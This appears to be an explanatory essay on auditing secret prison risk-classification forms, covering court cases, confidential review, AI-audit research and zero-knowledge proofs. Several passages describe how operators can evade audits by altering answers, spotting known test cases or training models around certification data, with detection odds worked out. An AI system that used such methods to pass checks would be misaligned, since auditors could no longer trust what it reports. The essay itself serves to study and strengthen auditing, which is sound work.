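A US plaintiff can demand documents only after the lawsuit survives the pleading stage. Canadian prisoners have had more success. Several men serving life sentences challenged their transfers from minimum to medium security, which relied on a computerised scale. In 2005 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for them because the prison service had not disclosed the scoring matrix, according to the law firm Harper Grey. In November 2025 the same court decided that federal prisoners can also challenge a refusal to move them to a lower-security prison, according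 to *Supreme Court decision fundamentally changes how courts treat internal prison decisions* (Hill, 2025).

These cases can put scores on the public record one person at a time. In a 2026 decision published by the Nova Scotia Courts, the evidence included a prisoner's reclassification scale and the parole officer's recommendation of maximum security. Pennsylvania prisoners have a weaker basis for such cases because, as the court in *Weaver* noted, they have no right to any particular housing.

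Confidential review is a compromise. An inspector with the form could score the whole file, rescore it with one item deleted or a cutpoint moved, and publish how the racial gap changes without publishing the points. Chicago's inspector general settled several questions about the city's list without releasing its weights. But the public has to trust arithmetic it can't check.

Laws on algorithms are another possibility. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act among the laws that increasingly require outside assessments of high-risk systems. The Act doesn't govern a Pennsylvania prison, and a points form that a committee wrote by hand may not count as AI.

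### If the operator alters its answers

An audit that relies on an operator's answers can fail if the operator changes them. Godinot and colleagues give the example of Meta's public ad library, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms and deleted the ads those searches would find. The library then looked cleaner than the advertising users saw.

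An operator can hide a small gap by changing only a few answers. Suppose an auditor submits 200 invented files for each of two groups, and the groups' rates under the scored levels differ by one percentage point more than the auditor will tolerate. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so the operator has to change only two.

The auditor can include some cases whose true answers are known. If the operator can't recognise them, the auditor would catch two changes among 400 only about 2.5 percent of the time with five such cases, and about 22 percent of the time with 50.

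Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the operator which cases count. The operator answers a much larger set, and the auditor picks a random part of it using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching entries from a list without revealing which ones. They calculated the effect for a model trained on the Florida COMPAS data, whose rates differed by 16 points between racial groups. To hide half of this gap in an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, an operator would have to change 39 answers, and 50 known cases would catch it 68 percent of the time. With the hidden selection, they calculated that the operator would have to change 156 answers among 2,778 cases, and the chance of detection would be 90 percent.

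The improvement may be smaller than that. The calculation assumes an operator who wants a wide safety margin and so makes 156 changes to remove the whole gap. An operator willing to accept roughly even odds of passing could remove half the gap with 78 changes. That is the same share of cases as 39 out of 1,389, so the known cases would reveal the changes no more often than before.

In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor who has a private set of cases with correct answers and becomes suspicious when the operator disagrees with too many of them. They prove that the set must stay private, because an operator who knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. In their experiments, operators could often hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 points. They tested four combinations of task and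 model with up to 5,000 queries, and the gap an operator could hide fell to zero in only one, where the task was to judge whether a celebrity in a photo is smiling. That task is easy, so the auditor can allow very few disagreements.

A points form should be easier still, because each set of answers has only one correct level. An auditor could collect scored levels from prisoners' own papers or court files and withhold the prisoners' names from the department. If any of the department's test results didn't match these levels, the mismatch would need an explanation, such as a clerical error or a revision of the form. Altering a few results would also be risky for the department, because the altered levels may not fit any additive rule. To avoid this, it would have to produce every result from a complete false form that also matched the real decisions the auditor had collected.

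### Proofs that a secret rule was applied

Cryptography can let a department prove things about its form without showing it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) explains the two main tools. A *commitment* is a short string that the department calculates from the form and publishes. The string reveals nothing about the points, but the department can't later swap in another form that matches it. A *zero-knowledge proof* then shows that a statement about the hidden form is true without revealing anything else. For each prisoner, the department could prove that the committed form gives the recorded level for the answers staff entered.

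The proof would rule out secret revisions and special treatment in the scoring. It wouldn't show that the answers were true or the points reasonable, and it wouldn't cover discretionary overrides.

Researchers have also built proofs of fairness. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system that proves a bound on a model's unfairness from its weights and summary information about the inputs. A proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters, so computing time shouldn't be an obstacle for a form with a few dozen. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes proofs for models already in use.

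Such certificates can mislead if the operator knows the test data in advance. Luck and colleagues built models that passed an audit with over 99 percent accuracy but were right less than 30 percent of the time on new cases of the same kind. The proofs were sound, but the operator had designed the training data around the test. Six of the nine published schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing on fresh data that is independent of the model and its training data.

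For a prison form, the department would publish its commitment first, and the auditor would then choose the test files. A short additive form also leaves less room for this trick than a large model does, because a few dozen numbers can't encode special behaviour for hundreds of test files. But an outsider can't set up any of these proofs unless the department agrees to them or a court or legislature requires them.
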